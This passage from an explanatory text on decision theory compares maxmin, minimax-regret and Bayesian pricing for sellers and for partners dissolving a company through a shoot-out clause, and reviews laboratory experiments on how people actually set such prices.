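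For uniform distributions and many others, no way of learning can push the seller below 0.225 if she keeps to prices of 0.45 and 0.375, even if Nature uses a plan that is not the worst in every period. The buyer who learned nothing and expected a price of 0.25 held her to 0.20, but that plan works only if she cuts her second price to 0.25. If she keeps to 0.45 and 0.375, the same buyer gains 0.55 by buying now and only 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.50 by waiting, so he buys at once.

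In earlier work on decision theory, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a condition on sets of priors, called rectangularity, that keeps maxmin choices consistent over time. Roughly, the set must contain every combination of a belief about the next step with beliefs about later steps. The condition does not apply directly to this seller because she is unsure how the buyer will learn, as well as which prior is right. Working backwards achieves the same consistency by limiting what Nature can commit to.

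The match with a Bayesian problem holds for any fixed number of periods. If the seller can make offers indefinitely, it still holds under mild conditions when the lowest possible valuation is above zero, because she is then certain to sell within a limited number of periods. If valuations can be arbitrarily close to zero, other outcomes are possible, including one in which she asks the same price in every period and may never sell. This cannot happen in the corresponding Bayesian problem.

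## Pricing to minimise regret

A maxmin seller who asks 1 because the buyer's valuation may be anywhere from 1 to 100 could miss out on 99. An alternative is minimax regret, which *Robustness of the K-Double Auction under Knightian Uncertainty* (Shafer, 2016) traces to a 1951 proposal by Leonard Savage. Regret is the payoff someone loses compared with what she would have earned had she known the other party's valuation. A seller who follows minimax regret asks the price that makes her largest possible regret as small as possible.

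Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller and the buyer values it at 4, 6 or 10. The seller considers only those three prices, and the buyer accepts when indifferent.

| Price | Revenue if his valuation is 4 | Revenue if it is 6 | Revenue if it is 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

A maxmin seller asks 4, the highest price at which she is sure to sell. She then misses out on 6 if the buyer would have paid 10. At a price of 6, the most a seller can miss out on is 4, either by losing a buyer who would have paid 4 or by undercharging one who would have paid 10. Asking 6 therefore minimises a seller's largest regret.

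Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, defend minimising regret with the example of a disaster in which every option turns out badly. A planner who looks only at the worst outcome picks whichever option does best in the disaster, even if her choice makes almost no difference in that scenario and a great deal of difference in all the others. Anderson and Zachary also simulated choices among three options with random costs between 0 and 1 in each of two equally likely scenarios. Minimising the largest regret led to an average cost of 0.329, slightly lower than the 0.343 from minimising the largest cost.

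A Bayesian names the same price whether she minimises expected regret or maximises expected payoff, because her price does not affect the payoff she could have had with full knowledge.

### The best fixed price

Suppose the buyer's valuation is between 0 and 1 and the item is worth c to the seller, who asks a price p above c. If the buyer's valuation is at least p, he buys, and she regrets not asking for his whole valuation. Her regret is largest, at 1 − p, when his valuation is 1. If his valuation is between c and p, she regrets losing a profitable sale, and her regret approaches p − c as his valuation approaches p.

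Raising the price reduces the regret from undercharging and increases the regret from losing a sale. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so 1 − p = p − c, and the best fixed price is

p = (1 + c)/2.

A risk-neutral Bayesian with a uniform prior names the same price. She weighs the probability that the buyer would pay a little more, 1 − p, against the profit she loses if the buyer drops out, p − c. Because the prior is uniform, that probability equals the distance from p to the top of the range, which is the regret from undercharging. The regret minimiser therefore solves the same equation, 1 − p = p − c, without using probabilities. Under the prior F(y) = √y, a Bayesian who has no use for the item (c = 0) asks 4/9, while a regret minimiser still asks 1/2.

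The owner who values her house at 8 and asks 9 may thus be a Bayesian with a uniform prior between 0 and 10, or she may have no prior and want to limit her regret. If an item is worth 4 to the seller and between 6 and 10 to the buyer, a seller who wants to limit her regret asks 7, whereas a maxmin seller asks 6.

The regret price depends heavily on the highest valuation the seller considers possible. If she has no use for the item and raises this maximum from 1 to 2, her price doubles from 1/2 to 1, however unlikely the new valuations are. Anderson and Zachary warn that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Here the price is determined by two scenarios, one where the buyer has the highest possible valuation and one where the buyer's valuation is just below the price.

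### When both sides name a price

Ayvaz-Cavdaroglu, Kachani and Maglaras (2013), in *Revenue Maximization via Sequential Bilateral Negotiations*, find the same coincidence when the buyer also names a price. The seller submits an ask and the buyer a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at a weighted average of the two, with weight k on the bid. Each knows only the range of the other's valuation and minimises their own largest regret, given how the other bids. The resulting strategies are also an equilibrium for two Bayesians with uniform priors.

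If k is 0, the seller sets the price alone and asks (1 + c)/2, as before. If the price is instead halfway between the bid and the ask, and both valuations lie between 0 and 1, a seller with valuation c asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with valuation v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. They trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

This result requires each side to anticipate the other's strategy. The highest bid the seller can then face is 3/4, because even a buyer with a valuation of 1 bids less than 1. Shafer instead studies traders who treat every bid between 0 and 1 as possible. Such a seller asks 2c/3 + 1/3, which is more than the Bayesian with a uniform prior asks.

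Shafer also finds that these traders submit the same bids and asks no matter how many others are in the market. A Bayesian in a large auction will usually ask close to her own valuation, because she is unlikely to affect the price. A regret minimiser does not consider how likely she is to affect the price, so she keeps asking too much and misses profitable trades.

A seller who acts as if valuations were uniformly distributed can also lose revenue when they are not. Ayvaz-Cavdaroglu and colleagues simulated a developer deciding which bids to accept for 500 flats, with buyers' valuations between $1 million and $2 million. Under the uniform assumption, the developer earned 97 per cent of the full-information revenue when valuations followed a normal distribution, but only 71 per cent under an exponential distribution and 60 per cent under a Gumbel distribution, both of which are skewed.

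### Drawing the price at random

*Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) studies a seller who has no use for the item and knows only the range of possible valuations. By drawing her price at random, she can reduce her largest regret from 1/2 to 1/e, or about 0.37. Here e is Euler's number, not the size of a possible error in the prior.

The seller draws her price from the interval between 1/e and 1, with density 1/p at each price p. A maxmin seller uses the same lottery if she knows only that valuations average 2/e, about 0.74. In both cases, the average revenue from a buyer with valuation v is linear in v if v is at least 1/e, and equals v − 1/e.

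The seller's expected revenue from a buyer with a valuation v of at least 1/e is v − 1/e. With full knowledge she would have earned v, so her expected regret is 1/e for every such buyer. A buyer with a valuation below 1/e pays nothing, but the seller's regret is then only v, which is less than 1/e. Bergemann and Schlag note that buyers with low valuations cannot cause much regret, and the seller prices them out of the market.

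To prove that no other lottery does better, Hartline gives Nature a prior under which the buyer's valuation is at least p with probability 1/(ep), for every price p from 1/e to 1. The same prior is worst for the maxmin seller with a known mean of 2/e. Every price from 1/e to 1 earns 1/e on average, and lower prices earn less. A seller who knew the buyer's valuation would earn 2/e on average. The expected regret of a seller who doesn't know it is therefore at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e, whatever price or lottery she chooses.

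A Bayesian with this prior is indifferent among all prices from 1/e to 1, so she would also be willing to use the lottery. But if valuations are uniform, the lottery earns about 0.20 on average and sells to 37 per cent of buyers, compared with 0.25 and 50 per cent at a fixed price of 1/2.

A lower limit on valuations makes no difference if it is less than 1/e of the upper limit. Above that level, according to *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023), the seller sets her price at the lower limit with some probability and otherwise draws a higher price at random. For valuations between 6 and 10, she asks 6 about 49 per cent of the time. Her largest expected regret is then about 3.1, compared with 4 if she always asks 6.

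Hartline objects that minimax regret errs in the opposite direction from maxmin, because the richest buyers determine the price. He prefers to maximise the lowest ratio of the seller's expected revenue to what she could have earned. For valuations between 1 and 100, this means asking 1 with probability 0.18 and otherwise drawing a higher price at random. The table applies his formulas to that range.

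| Rule | Lowest expected revenue | Lowest share of the achievable revenue | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Minimax regret | 0 | 0% | 36.8 |
| Highest guaranteed share | 0.18 | 18% | 82.2 |

The regret minimiser never asks less than 36.8, so she may well sell nothing. If rich buyers are rare, that seems a large risk to take to avoid undercharging them. Extreme valuations matter less when the seller knows the distribution approximately. Bergemann and Schlag found in 2011 that in this case minimising regret and maxmin both lead to a lower price than the seller would set if she were certain of the distribution.

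### Regret in the shoot-out

In the shoot-out, a divider who knew the chooser's valuation y would buy at y/2 if y were below her own valuation x, and sell at just under y/2 if it were above. Suppose y can be anything from 0 to 1 and she must name a fixed price p below 1/2. Three kinds of chooser can cause her the largest regret:

- If y is 0, the chooser sells, and the divider pays p for a half share that she could have had for nothing. Her regret is p.
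- If y is 1, the chooser buys at p, though she would have paid almost 1/2. The divider's regret is 1/2 − p.
- If y is very close to 2p, the divider may buy when she should have sold, or sell when she should have bought. Her regret is then close to the difference between 2p and x.

The regrets p and 1/2 − p are equal at a price of 1/4. At that price the third regret is the difference between 1/2 and x, which is no larger than 1/4 as long as x is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every divider in that range therefore names 1/4. If her valuation is lower, she balances 2p − x against 1/2 − p, and if it is higher, she balances x − 2p against p. Her price is

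- (x + 1/2)/3 if x is below 1/4,
- 1/4 if x is between 1/4 and 3/4,
- x/3 if x is above 3/4.

| Divider's valuation | Hedging price, x/2 | Bayesian price, x/4 + 1/8 | Regret price | Largest regret at the hedging price | Largest regret at the regret price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
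| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The regret price no longer matches the Bayesian price under a uniform prior, except at a valuation of 1/2. At every other valuation, the Bayesian price lies between the hedging price and the regret price, so someone who wants to limit her regret gambles more than a Bayesian does. With a valuation of 0.1, she names 0.20 and loses 0.10 if the chooser sells. She accepts that risk because she would regret a price of 0.05 much more if the chooser turned out to value the company at 1.

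A divider who values the company at between 1/4 and 3/4 announces the same price whatever her exact valuation, so the chooser cannot infer that valuation from the price. The company then goes to the chooser whenever the chooser values it at more than 1/2, even if the divider values it more. If both valuations are independent and uniform, regret-minimising prices lose about 16 per cent of the gain from an efficient break-up, compared with 6.25 per cent for Bayesian prices and nothing for hedging prices. A divider in the middle range gets the same average payoff as if she had hedged, so she gains nothing on average from this loss.

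Unlike the seller, this divider cannot reduce her largest regret by drawing a price at random. Suppose the chooser's valuation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as it was for the chooser waiting for a permit. Any price p below 1/2 then gives an average regret of half of p plus half of 1/2 − p, which is always 1/4. Outside the middle range, drawing a price at random can help a little. A divider who thinks the company is worthless has a largest regret of 0.333 at her best fixed price, but can lower it to 0.315 by choosing 0.13 or 0.24 with equal probability.

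### Sealed offers between partners

Published work on regret in partnership break-ups concerns a different game from price announcement. *Minimizing Regret when Dissolving a Partnership* (Athanassoglou, Brams and Sethuraman, 2008) studies the K+1 auction, in which the higher of two sealed offers wins. The offers are for the whole company, so the winner pays half of a price between them. Each partner knows only that the other's valuation is between 0 and 1, and measures regret against the best offer she could have made had she known the other's offer.

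If the price is halfway between the offers, partners with valuations from 5/12 to 7/12 all offer 1/2. This range is narrower than the flat stretch in the shoot-out. When both partners' valuations fall within it, their offers are the same, so the one who values the company less may get it. A partner's largest regret is between 1/12 and 1/6, compared with between 1/4 and 1/3 for the divider in a shoot-out.

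The flat stretch disappears if the price equals the higher offer or the lower one. A partner with valuation v then offers 2v/3 or 2v/3 + 1/3, respectively, and the company goes to whoever values it more. Risk-neutral Bayesians with uniform priors make the same offers in equilibrium, according to a formula that Athanassoglou and colleagues take from earlier work. When the price is the average of the two offers, the regret minimiser's offer generally differs from the Bayesian's. Whether a regret minimiser acts as if her prior were uniform therefore depends on how the price is set.

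Athanassoglou and colleagues criticise the ordinary shoot-out for making the partner who names the price indifferent between buying and selling. This is true if she names the hedging price. But if she minimised her regret, as the partners in their own model do, she would be indifferent only if her valuation were 1/2.

### When an extra option changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the seller whose buyer has a valuation of 4, 6 or 10 may ask only 4 or 6. If she asks 4, her regret is at most 2, because she could not have asked 10. If she asks 6, her regret could be 4, so she asks 4. If she may also ask 10, she switches to 6. A broker who wanted a higher price could therefore raise it by adding 10 to the list. Anderson and Zachary describe a similar danger when firms propose projects to a public planner.

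When only two prices are available, she prefers 4 to 6, 6 to 10, and 10 to 4, so no single ranking of prices can describe her choices. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a related example, in which removing one action breaks a player's indifference between two others, and notes that this never happens under maxmin expected utility.

Defenders reply that every rule for decisions without known probabilities violates some desirable condition. Shafer sets out the trade-off between three such conditions, using results by the economist Jörg Stoye and others. The first is that irrelevant options should not affect the choice. The second, independence, is that a preference between two actions should not change if a third action may replace either of them with the same known probability. The third, symmetry, is that relabelling, merging or splitting the possible states should not affect the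 choice, so that no state counts for more because it seems more likely. Bayesian rules violate symmetry, maxmin violates independence, and minimax regret lets irrelevant options affect the choice. Symmetry is reasonable for someone who has no idea of the probabilities, but a seller who knows that rich buyers are rare has good grounds to reject it.

In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) treats the influence of irrelevant options as a sign that the decision maker perceives ambiguity. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) likewise rules out this influence only among actions whose payoffs depend on the observed data alone.

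Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition, as Anderson and Zachary explain. A new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every possible case, some old option is at least as good. In the seller's example, the price of 10 fails this test because it is better than every old price when the buyer's valuation is 10. If the seller can already ask any amount in the buyer's range, her list includes the best price for every possible buyer, so the broker cannot change her decision by adding another.

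## What people do in laboratory shoot-outs

An experimenter can assign valuations to subjects and check whether each divider names a price equal to half her valuation. Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012), in *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, tested the shoot-out with private valuations and compared it with a winner's-bid auction, in which the higher bidder buys the other partner's half at her own bid.

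Standard theory accounted for many of the patterns in the experiments, but it did not easily explain why many subjects bid their valuations, especially in the shoot-out. A divider who prices the whole company at her own valuation sets the price of a half share at half that valuation, which is the hedging price.

In theory the auction is efficient and the shoot-out is not, but in the laboratory the shoot-out did at least as well. Kittsteiner and colleagues attribute this to the subjects who bid their valuations. A hedging divider makes the outcome efficient on her own, whereas an auction is efficient only if both partners bid in the same way. If valuations are uniform between 0 and 100, Bayesians in equilibrium bid two thirds of their valuations. A partner who values the company at 60 and bids 60 then beats a Bayesian who values it at 80 and bids about 53.

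### Reasons for naming half one's valuation

A maxmin divider names half her valuation to protect herself against the worst case, but other people might name the same price for other reasons. Someone who wants to be fair may choose it because it makes the two sides of the deal worth the same to her. Someone else may simply base the price on what she honestly thinks the company is worth.

A subject may also find the Bayesian price too much trouble to work out, especially if her valuation is near the median, where that price would earn her little extra.

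Valuations far from the median are the most informative, because at those valuations a Bayesian divider, one with moderate doubts and a fully ignorant one name clearly different prices. But full ignorance, fairness and honesty all lead to the same price as each other at any given valuation, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart by varying the valuation alone.

If the experimenter announces the distribution of valuations, as a test of the Bayesian theory normally requires, a subject who believes the announcement has a single prior, so maxmin expected utility also recommends the Bayesian price. If she still names half her valuation, ambiguity aversion is a less likely reason than fairness, honesty, confusion, or doubt that the chooser will take the better deal.

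That last doubt may be reasonable. Brown and Velez (2016), in *The costs and benefits of symmetry in common-ownership allocation problems*, let partners know each other's valuations, so the divider did not have to guess them. The shoot-out did significantly better than the winner's-bid auction. The main influence on its performance was reciprocity, the tendency to repay treatment one considers kind or unkind, rather than bounded rationality.

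If a divider wants to buy and names a price just over half the chooser's valuation, the chooser loses little by retaliating and buying instead. So a subject who expects resentment has a reason to move her price towards the hedging price, even when she knows the chooser's valuation exactly.

### A company that pays out from an Ellsberg urn

In Oechssler and Roomets's laboratory experiment, the ambiguity was about the company itself. The 220 subjects, mostly undergraduates, took part in Heidelberg in July 2022. Each pair jointly owned an asset, and each partner also had €10 in cash. A bag held 20 marbles, blue and yellow in unknown proportion. Whoever ended up with the asset picked a colour and received €20 if a marble drawn from the bag matched it, and nothing otherwise.

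Every subject went through three procedures in random order, with a new partner each time. In one, the partners could chat and make proposals for five minutes, and they lost the asset if they did not agree. In another, a K+1 auction, the higher bidder paid the average of the two bids for a half share. In the shoot-out, each subject wrote down the price she would announce as divider and the minimum price at which she would sell as chooser. If the divider's price was below that minimum, the chooser bought instead.

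Afterwards, the subjects stated how much money they considered as good as a bet on the same bag with a €15 prize, and did the same for a bet on a fair coin. A die roll determined whether one of the three procedures or this questionnaire counted for payment. Subjects earned €22.51 on average for about an hour.

On average they valued the coin bet at €6.78 and the bag at €5.80. About 44 per cent were averse to ambiguity, meaning they valued the bag less than the coin. Another 45 per cent valued the two equally, and 11 per cent preferred the bag. Scaled to a prize of €20, the average valuation of the company was about €7.73, and half of that was about €3.87.

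| What subjects wrote down | Average | Middle half of the answers | Increase per extra euro of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divider's price | €3.76 | €3.00 to €4.98 | €0.11 |
| Chooser's minimum price | €5.06 | €4.00 to €6.00 | €0.07 |
| Auction bid | €4.42 | €3.07 to €5.00 | €0.14 |

The average price is close to half the average valuation, but this is weak evidence of hedging, because a Bayesian with an average valuation and a prior whose median was near €7.73 would name about the same price.

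The increase per euro is a better guide. It should be 50 cents for a maxmin divider. Oechssler and Roomets compare their data with a Bayesian whose prior is triangular between €0 and €20, and whose increase is about 23 cents over most of the range. They also include Bauch and Riedel's divider, who thinks the same prior may be off by up to €4.

| Divider's valuation | Bayesian price | Price with the band | Maxmin price | Price on the line fitted to the data |
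|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4 | €3.63 | €2.51 | €2.00 | €3.33 |
| €16 | €6.37 | €7.49 | €8.00 | €4.70 |

The fitted line is close to the Bayesian price at a low valuation and well below all three predictions at a high one. Subjects' prices responded to their valuations even less than the Bayesian theory predicts, but ambiguity aversion should have made them respond more than that theory predicts.

The choosers' answers make it hard to conclude much from this. A chooser's best minimum price is half her valuation, whatever she believes about the divider, so it should also rise by 50 cents for each extra euro of valuation. It rose by about 7 cents, which is not significantly different from zero. Errors in the measured valuations would flatten all three lines. But if such errors had reduced the choosers' figure from 50 cents to 7, the dividers' true figure would have to be more than 80 cents, which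 is inconsistent with all of the theories. The estimates are too imprecise to put much weight on this calculation.

Oechssler and Roomets trust the questionnaire more than the minimum prices because its task was simpler. They conclude that much of the shoot-out's inefficiency came from the choosers, although in theory it comes from the dividers. A chooser with the average valuation and the average minimum price would buy at €4.50, for a net gain of €3.23, when she could have sold for €4.50. Perhaps the words "minimum price" made some subjects think like sellers holding out for more. In an ordinary shoot-out, the chooser sees the price first and only has to compare two amounts.

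### How often the right partner got the company

The partner with the higher stated valuation got the asset in 61 per cent of shoot-outs and 64 per cent of auctions, a small but statistically significant difference. Under free bargaining, the figure was only 45 per cent, largely because 32 per cent of pairs failed to agree. In a similar experiment by Hyndman, which allowed chat but used a risky asset with known odds, more than 97 per cent of pairs agreed within four minutes. Oechssler and Roomets suspect that ambiguity caused the breakdowns, though they did not run a version with known odds.

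They also measured the winner's valuation of the asset on the scale of the €15 questionnaire bet. It averaged €5.97 in the shoot-out and €6.13 in the auction. Always giving the asset to the partner who valued it more would have produced an average of €7.22, so the two procedures achieved 83 and 85 per cent of the maximum. But tossing a coin would have produced €5.80, or 80 per cent. Of the €1.42 difference between the coin toss and the maximum, the shoot-out gained about 12 per cent and the auction about 23 per cent.

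This ranking is the reverse of the one in Kittsteiner and colleagues' experiment. The choosers' erratic minimum prices seem a more likely reason than the difference between the two experiments' auctions, which probably does not explain the reversal. In *Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions*, Brown and Velez (2019) found that a winner's-bid auction was more efficient than an average-price auction, at least when partners know each other's valuations. The auction that beat the shoot-out in Heidelberg was therefore, if anything, the less efficient kind.

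### Ambiguity about the asset

Bauch and Riedel's theory is about uncertainty over the chooser's valuation, but in the Heidelberg experiment the ambiguity was about what the company would pay. Oechssler and Roomets acknowledge that no existing theory fits their experiment exactly, but argue that an ambiguous asset should also make subjects less certain of one another's valuations. This link is plausible but indirect. The experiment also had no shoot-out with a known mix of marbles for comparison, so its results don't show how much the ambiguity changed prices.

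The hedging price also offers less protection here. A subject who values the company at €8 and names €4 ends up with €14 if she sells, and with €26 or €6 if she buys, depending on the marble. The price makes her indifferent between buying and selling, but her payoff is still uncertain if she buys. A maxmin subject who was fully ignorant of the mix and had already chosen a colour would value the asset at zero and name a price of zero, but the average subject was far less pessimistic.

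Hedging could be checked without the questionnaire. A subject who hedges as divider and follows her own interest as chooser writes the same number in both roles, whatever her valuation. On average the minimum price was €1.29 above the divider's price, so the subjects as a group did not do this. Oechssler and Roomets (2026) have published the individual answers in *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership [Dataset]*, so others could count how many subjects wrote the same number twice.

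An auction experiment by Yu and Chmura gives some support to the idea that ambiguity encourages caution. According to Oechssler and Roomets, when the winner paid her own bid, subjects who owned equal shares bid more under ambiguity than the Bayesian equilibrium predicts. With uniform valuations, a Bayesian in that auction bids less than half her valuation for a half share, so somewhat higher bids are closer to the maxmin bid.

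### Avoiding the divider's role

Most shoot-out experiments assign subjects their roles. In *Breaking-up should not be hard to do!*, Brown and Van Essen (2022) instead used a war of attrition to decide who became the divider. Van Essen and Wooders report that subjects incurred significant waiting costs to avoid that role.

This result is evidence against full ignorance, because a fully ignorant maxmin partner can be sure of only half her valuation in either role and so would not pay to wait. It does not distinguish a Bayesian from a partner with moderate doubts, since both expect more as chooser. Some subjects may also have waited because naming a price is harder than responding to one.

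Brooks and colleagues tested whether people use the shoot-out clause when they can make other offers. The subjects, 116 University of Alberta students, played sixteen rounds and earned about $22 each. A jointly owned company was worth 150 tokens with probability three quarters and 400 otherwise, and sole ownership added 100. One partner could offer to buy the other's half, offer to sell her own, or make a shoot-out offer. She chose from six prices between 105 and 270. If the other partner rejected an ordinary offer, they remained co-owners.

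Suppose both partners know that the company is worth 150 under joint ownership and so 250 to a single owner. A shoot-out offer at 125 gives each of them 125. A partner who instead makes an ordinary offer to buy at 105 gets 145, and the other should accept because staying together is worth only 75 to him. The theory therefore predicts that nobody makes a shoot-out offer.

| Who knows the company's value | Shoot-out offers, value low | Shoot-out offers, value high | Partners stay together, value low | Partners stay together, value high |
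|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both partners | 6% | 9% | 14% | 16% |
| Only the partner receiving the offer | 16% overall | 16% overall | 24% | 51% |
| Only the partner making the offer | 38% | 28% | 26% | 39% |

Subjects mostly avoided the clause, but they used it in a substantial share of cases when only the partner making the offer knew the value. Brooks and colleagues suggest that some of those who avoided it feared rejection, disliked risk or found ordinary offers too complicated. The few who used the clause when both partners knew the value seem to have understood it. They named a price of 125 in 92 per cent of cases when the value was low and 250 every time it was high. Each price is half of what a sole owner would have at that value.

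The fear of rejection had some basis, since recipients rejected 16 per cent of ordinary offers at the predicted prices when both partners knew that the value was low. Such an offer still earned about 134 tokens on average (0.84 × 145 + 0.16 × 75), compared with 125 from the clause. The clause would have earned more if recipients had accepted fewer than about 71 per cent of these offers.

The prediction for a partner who did not know the company's value would have been the same if that value had been ambiguous. If she offers to buy at 105, she earns 145 when the value is low and the other partner accepts. When the value is high, he refuses, and she keeps a half share worth 200. A Bayesian who knows the odds expects 158.75, and a maxmin partner who trusts him to follow his own interest is sure of at least 145. The best shoot-out offer gives either of them 125. The rarity of shoot-out offers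 in this experiment therefore does not show whether the subjects had priors.

### A test that would separate the two dividers

A direct test would give each divider a known valuation and make only the chooser's valuation ambiguous. Suppose the divider knows that one box contains valuations spread evenly between 0 and 60 and another contains valuations spread evenly between 40 and 100. An assistant draws a ball from an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportion. The chooser's valuation comes from the low box if the ball is red and from the high box if it is black.

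A Bayesian who considers the boxes equally likely has a prior with a median of 50. A maxmin divider who cannot rule out any mix of balls faces a band whose edges have medians of 30 and 70. The table gives the prices for risk-neutral dividers.

| Divider's valuation | Bayesian price | Maxmin expected utility | Half her valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
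| 70 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 90 | 32.5 | 40 | 45 |

Valuations of 30 and 70 distinguish the Bayesian from the maxmin divider. Valuations of 10 and 90 distinguish the maxmin divider from people who always name half their valuation, whether out of fairness, honesty or fear of a hostile chooser.

Prices from the urn alone would not distinguish a maxmin divider from a risk-averse Bayesian, because both stay closer to half their valuation. The same subjects should therefore name prices again when a fair coin picks the box. With the coin, a maxmin divider has a single prior and names the Bayesian price. When the urn replaces the coin, she lowers her price from 20 to 15 at a valuation of 30 and raises it from 30 to 35 at a valuation of 70. A milder aversion to ambiguity would move both prices in the same directions, but by less. People who always name half their valuation would not change their prices.

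A Bayesian who suspected that the urn favoured one of the boxes might change her price. But she would have no reason to lower it at either valuation if she thought the high box more likely, or to raise it at either valuation if she thought the low box more likely. Only ambiguity aversion predicts both a lower price at a valuation of 30 and a higher price at 70.

Each valuation needs its own urn. Suppose one urn picks a single box for both valuations, and the experimenter pays for one of the two prices at random. A subject who treats her two answers as one plan can name prices of 20 and 30 and expect 26.67 on average whichever box is picked, compared with 25 if she hedges both times, so even a maxmin subject would look like a Bayesian. With separate urns, the low box may come up when her valuation is 30 and the high box when it is 70. The same plan then averages only 23.33, so a maxmin subject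 hedges.

The experimenter should also fill the urns before assigning valuations, so that subjects have no reason to suspect a trick. At first, a computer that always takes the better deal should play the chooser, so that resentment and mistakes don't affect the choices. If prices move closer to half the valuation when people replace the computer, the difference reflects concerns about the chooser's behaviour or welfare, since the boxes are the same.

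The sample would have to be fairly large. In the Heidelberg shoot-out, prices had a standard deviation of €1.59 on a scale from €0 to €10, which corresponds to about 8 tokens here. If one group faced the coin and another the urn, an experimenter would need about 40 subjects per group at each valuation for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 5 tokens at the 5 per cent significance level. Testing the same people under both conditions should require fewer subjects, because much of the variation between them would cancel out.
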